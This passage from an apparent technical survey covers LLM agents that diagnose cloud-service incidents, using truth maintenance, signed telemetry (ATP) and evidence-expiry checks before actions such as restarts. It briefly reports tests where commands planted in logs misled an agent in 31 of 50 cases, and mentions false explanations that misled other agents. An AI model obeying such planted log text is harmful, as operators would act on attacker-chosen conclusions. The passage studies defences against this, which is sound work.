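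Because a new kind of failure has no route, PRIME would abstain or report something weaker, such as that payment calls are timing out. This is safe but leaves the engineer without a diagnosis. The operator could let the agent add routes as it investigates, but then the rules would no longer be independent of the evidence. For example, an agent that had already seen the database at full load could write a rule under which full load counts as proof.

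As a compromise, the agent could write the route for each new hypothesis before running the queries that test it. The route would have to include at least one check that would fail if any of the rival explanations were true instead. Khosravi and Huo did not test this, and it would not remove the risk of a bad rule. In Grafana's index incident, a rule that counted heavy queries and busy servers as enough evidence of a query storm would have led the agent to accept the wrong cause.

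De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, describes LOCAL, an older program that finds faults in electronic circuits without a list of routes. It assumes that every component works and uses this assumption to predict each measurement. If a measurement contradicts a prediction, at least one of the components that the prediction relied on is faulty. The best next measurement is the one that reveals most about the assumptions still in doubt.

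LOCAL depends on accurate models of how components behave, which operators rarely have for a payment service. But its other requirement, a record of the assumptions behind each prediction, carries over to cloud systems, and truth maintenance provides that record.

### How truth maintenance withdraws a conclusion

A truth maintenance system records the reasons for each conclusion and updates the conclusions when a reason fails. Doyle's *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (1977) presented algorithms that do this step by step, without repeating all the reasoning. Doyle (1983) preferred "reason maintenance" as "a less deceptive name". The newer name is more accurate because the system tracks whether a conclusion still has reasons, not whether it is true.

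In Doyle's design, as de Kleer summarises it, every statement is either in, meaning that it currently has support, or out. A justification consists of two lists. The statements on list $I$ must be in, and those on list $O$ must be out. If $J(n)$ is the set of justifications for statement $n$, and $\text{In}$ is the set of all statements that are in, then

$$n \in \text{In} \iff \exists\,(I,O) \in J(n):\; I \subseteq \text{In} \;\text{ and }\; O \cap \text{In} = \emptyset.$$

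The design also forbids circular support, so two statements cannot keep each other in.

Suppose the shop's checkout is slow again one morning. At 10:01, a metric shows its memory 98% full, and at 10:02 the agent recommends a restart. At 10:09, the monitoring team issues a correction: the program that measures memory had used half the real limit, so the true figure was 49%. The system would hold these statements:

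| Statement | Must be in | Must be out | At 10:02 | At 10:09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout is slow | Latency alert | | In | In |
| Memory is 98% full | 10:01 reading | Correction to that reading | In | Out |
| Checkout is running out of memory | Memory is 98% full | | In | Out |
| Restart checkout | Checkout is slow, checkout is running out of memory | | In | Out |
| Warn support staff about the restart | Restart checkout | | In | Out |

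The correction removes the only justification for the 98% figure, so the conclusions further down the table that depend on it, including the warning to support staff, also lose their support. The slow checkout still needs an explanation. A statement that loses its support may still be true. Checkout could have a memory problem that the metric doesn't show, so the agent should resume its investigation rather than report that memory is fine.

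The recommendation would still hold if it had independent support, such as a log entry showing that the operating system had stopped a checkout process for lack of memory. A dashboard that copies the metric would not help, because its justification would also depend on the 10:01 reading and would fail at the same time.

De Kleer's version directly stores the assumptions behind each statement. Let $A$ be the assumption that the memory metric is correct and $B$ the assumption that the log entry is genuine. With both sources, the restart has the label $\{\{A\},\{B\}\}$, so either assumption is enough to support it. A statement holds under a set of assumptions $E$ if at least one set in its label is contained in $E$. When the correction removes $A$, the software only has to check that $\{B\}$ is still contained in $E$.

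This design can also keep contradictory hypotheses side by side. De Kleer criticised earlier systems for allowing only one consistent set of beliefs at a time, which made it hard to compare two plausible solutions. An agent could work out the consequences of both the database explanation and the card provider explanation, then look for a record that distinguishes them. The drawback is that $n$ assumptions allow up to $2^n$ combinations, which is more than a million for 20 assumptions. To limit the work, the labels include only the smallest sufficient sets of assumptions.

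Both versions rely on the reasoning program to supply every justification, and a language model may supply the wrong ones. If the agent justified the restart only with the latency alert, the correction at 10:09 would not affect the recommendation. If it listed a metric that played no part in its decision, a correction to that metric would withdraw the recommendation for no good reason. The operator could use the evidence replacement test to find out which records the decision depends on.

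Ordinary code should withdraw a recommendation when the evidence behind it is corrected. Telling the agent about the correction may not be enough, because the models in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* sometimes kept a belief that later evidence contradicted.

PRIME's runtime covers part of this, since it can retract a recorded judgment and mark a check as disputed when two results disagree. But Khosravi and Huo tested retraction in only one scripted episode with four checks, and the records in their benchmark never change. A review also ends once the runtime accepts a conclusion, so nothing would withdraw it seven minutes later. If the agent repeats a check during the review, the runtime returns the stored result. An operator using live monitoring data would have to change this behavior, because the agent would otherwise get the old reading.

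### What the monitoring data must carry

Code can withdraw the restart only if the data link the correction to the original reading. *Agent-Native Telemetry*, a proposal from August 2026, replaces free-text logs with structured records of what changed in a system. Its format, the Agent Telemetry Protocol (ATP), provides much of the necessary information:

| Information | In the restart example | What ATP provides |
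|---|---|---|
| Source | The program that measures memory | A signature from the sending program |
| Time of validity | Measured at 10:01, useful for about five minutes | The time and the quality of the clock, but no standard expiry time |
| Trust level | A measured number, not text from a customer | Separate treatment of signed records, summaries and free text |
| Newer evidence | The correction at 10:09 | Numbered records, but no special record type for corrections |
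| Meaning of silence | Whether a missing reading means a lost connection | A status for every search: complete, gap, truncated or tampered |

The sending program groups its records into batches. It numbers and signs each batch and includes a digital fingerprint of the previous one. If someone alters or removes a batch, the fingerprint in the next batch no longer matches the batch before it. A separate store holds the number of the latest batch, which exposes the gap if the most recent batches are deleted.

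ATP keeps free text such as error messages outside the main record. The agent can request this text and receives it with a warning that it is untrusted, whereas AIOpsShield replaces such text. Each ATP summary gives the exact range of records it came from, so software could find every summary that a correction affects.

A proof for ATP shows that if a complete search for an error finds none, the monitoring observed and accepted no such error. A route in PRIME that requires the absence of an error would need this assurance, because otherwise a lost connection could satisfy the requirement. The proof doesn't cover components that nobody monitors.

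### What the proposal measured

The designers injected 120 faults into two demonstration applications and had several models diagnose them. These results are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The gateway is a service that tracks the state of each component and its dependencies.

| | Standard structured logs | ATP records | ATP with gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis F1 | 86.7% | 90.2% | 95.3% |
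| Tokens per incident | 34,180 | 11,460 | 3,820 |
| Average time to diagnosis | 184 s | 98 s | 46 s |

The signatures can't account for all of this improvement, because the gateway also does part of the agent's analysis in advance by finding failed health checks and nearby dependencies.

In a separate test of 60 cases, the agent had to say whether a healthy service had failed during an incident elsewhere. With conventional data, it wrongly suspected the service in 26.7% of answers, a figure that matches PRIME's only by coincidence. ATP correctly certified that the service had no fault in all 60 cases. When the designers cut network connections in 30 further trials, ATP reported a gap in the data in 28 and reported truncated data in the other two, so it never presented missing data as evidence that the service was healthy.

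ATP also detected all 500 changes its designers made to stored records. With ATP, none of 50 planted commands misled the agent, compared with 31 of 50 when it read standard structured logs. But the test did not include false explanations, the attack that misled Pasquini and colleagues' agents.

None of these tests involved a correction. At 10:01, the program that measures memory would have signed its wrong figure, and a search would have returned the status "complete". The signature proves where the figure came from but doesn't show that the program used the wrong memory limit. Someone still has to find the mistake and publish a correction that identifies the reading it replaces. An operator could add fields for corrections and expiry times to ATP's record formats, but the designers didn't test any.

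### Checking again before acting

Bilal and colleagues list outdated evidence among the new kinds of failure that language model agents bring to operations. They propose a contract for each level of autonomy, setting out the evidence an agent needs, the independent checks its actions must pass, and the duties to roll back and keep records. The checks include policy rules, human approval and a trial on a small part of the system.

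These checks mostly establish whether a change is permitted and safe. A restart of checkout at 10:10 could pass them all, because restarting is a permitted action, although the reason for it disappeared at 10:09. A further check would ask whether the recommendation still has support. If each justification $j$ of a recommendation $R$ is a set of records, the software should act at time $t$ only if

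$$\exists\, j \in J(R)\;\; \forall r \in j:\;\; t \le \text{expiry}(r) \;\text{ and }\; r \text{ has no correction at } t.$$

With an expiry time of five minutes for the memory reading, the check would have these results:

| Time of the restart | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 10:04 | Go ahead | The reading is three minutes old and has no correction |
| 10:08 | Stop and read the metric again | The reading expired at 10:06 |
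| 10:10 | Stop | The correction has arrived |

At 10:08, a new reading would probably show 98% again because the program still uses the wrong limit, and the restart would go ahead on fresh but false evidence. Expiry times protect against changes in the system, but guarding against a faulty measurement requires a correction or an independent source.

The check has to run after any human approval, because an engineer who approves the restart at 10:10 may be looking at a report from 10:02. A correction could also arrive just after the check, so the software should keep checking the evidence until the restart begins. Withdrawing the recommendation after that point can still warn the engineer that the original problem may remain, though it can't undo the restart.

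For language model agents that run computer systems, this full sequence is still a proposal. PRIME's main tests used records that don't change, and ATP's tests ended with a diagnosis. Bilal and colleagues' contract is their own synthesis, and none of the systems they compared was evaluated on the whole process. A useful test would correct or expire a record between the recommendation and the action, then count both the outdated actions that went ahead and the sound actions that the check blocked.

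If an outage also takes down the monitoring, every reading would soon expire, and a strict check would block all repairs just when the shop needs them. The operator has to decide in advance which actions may go ahead on old evidence. Pausing retries for a few minutes might qualify because it is easy to reverse, but deleting data should not.
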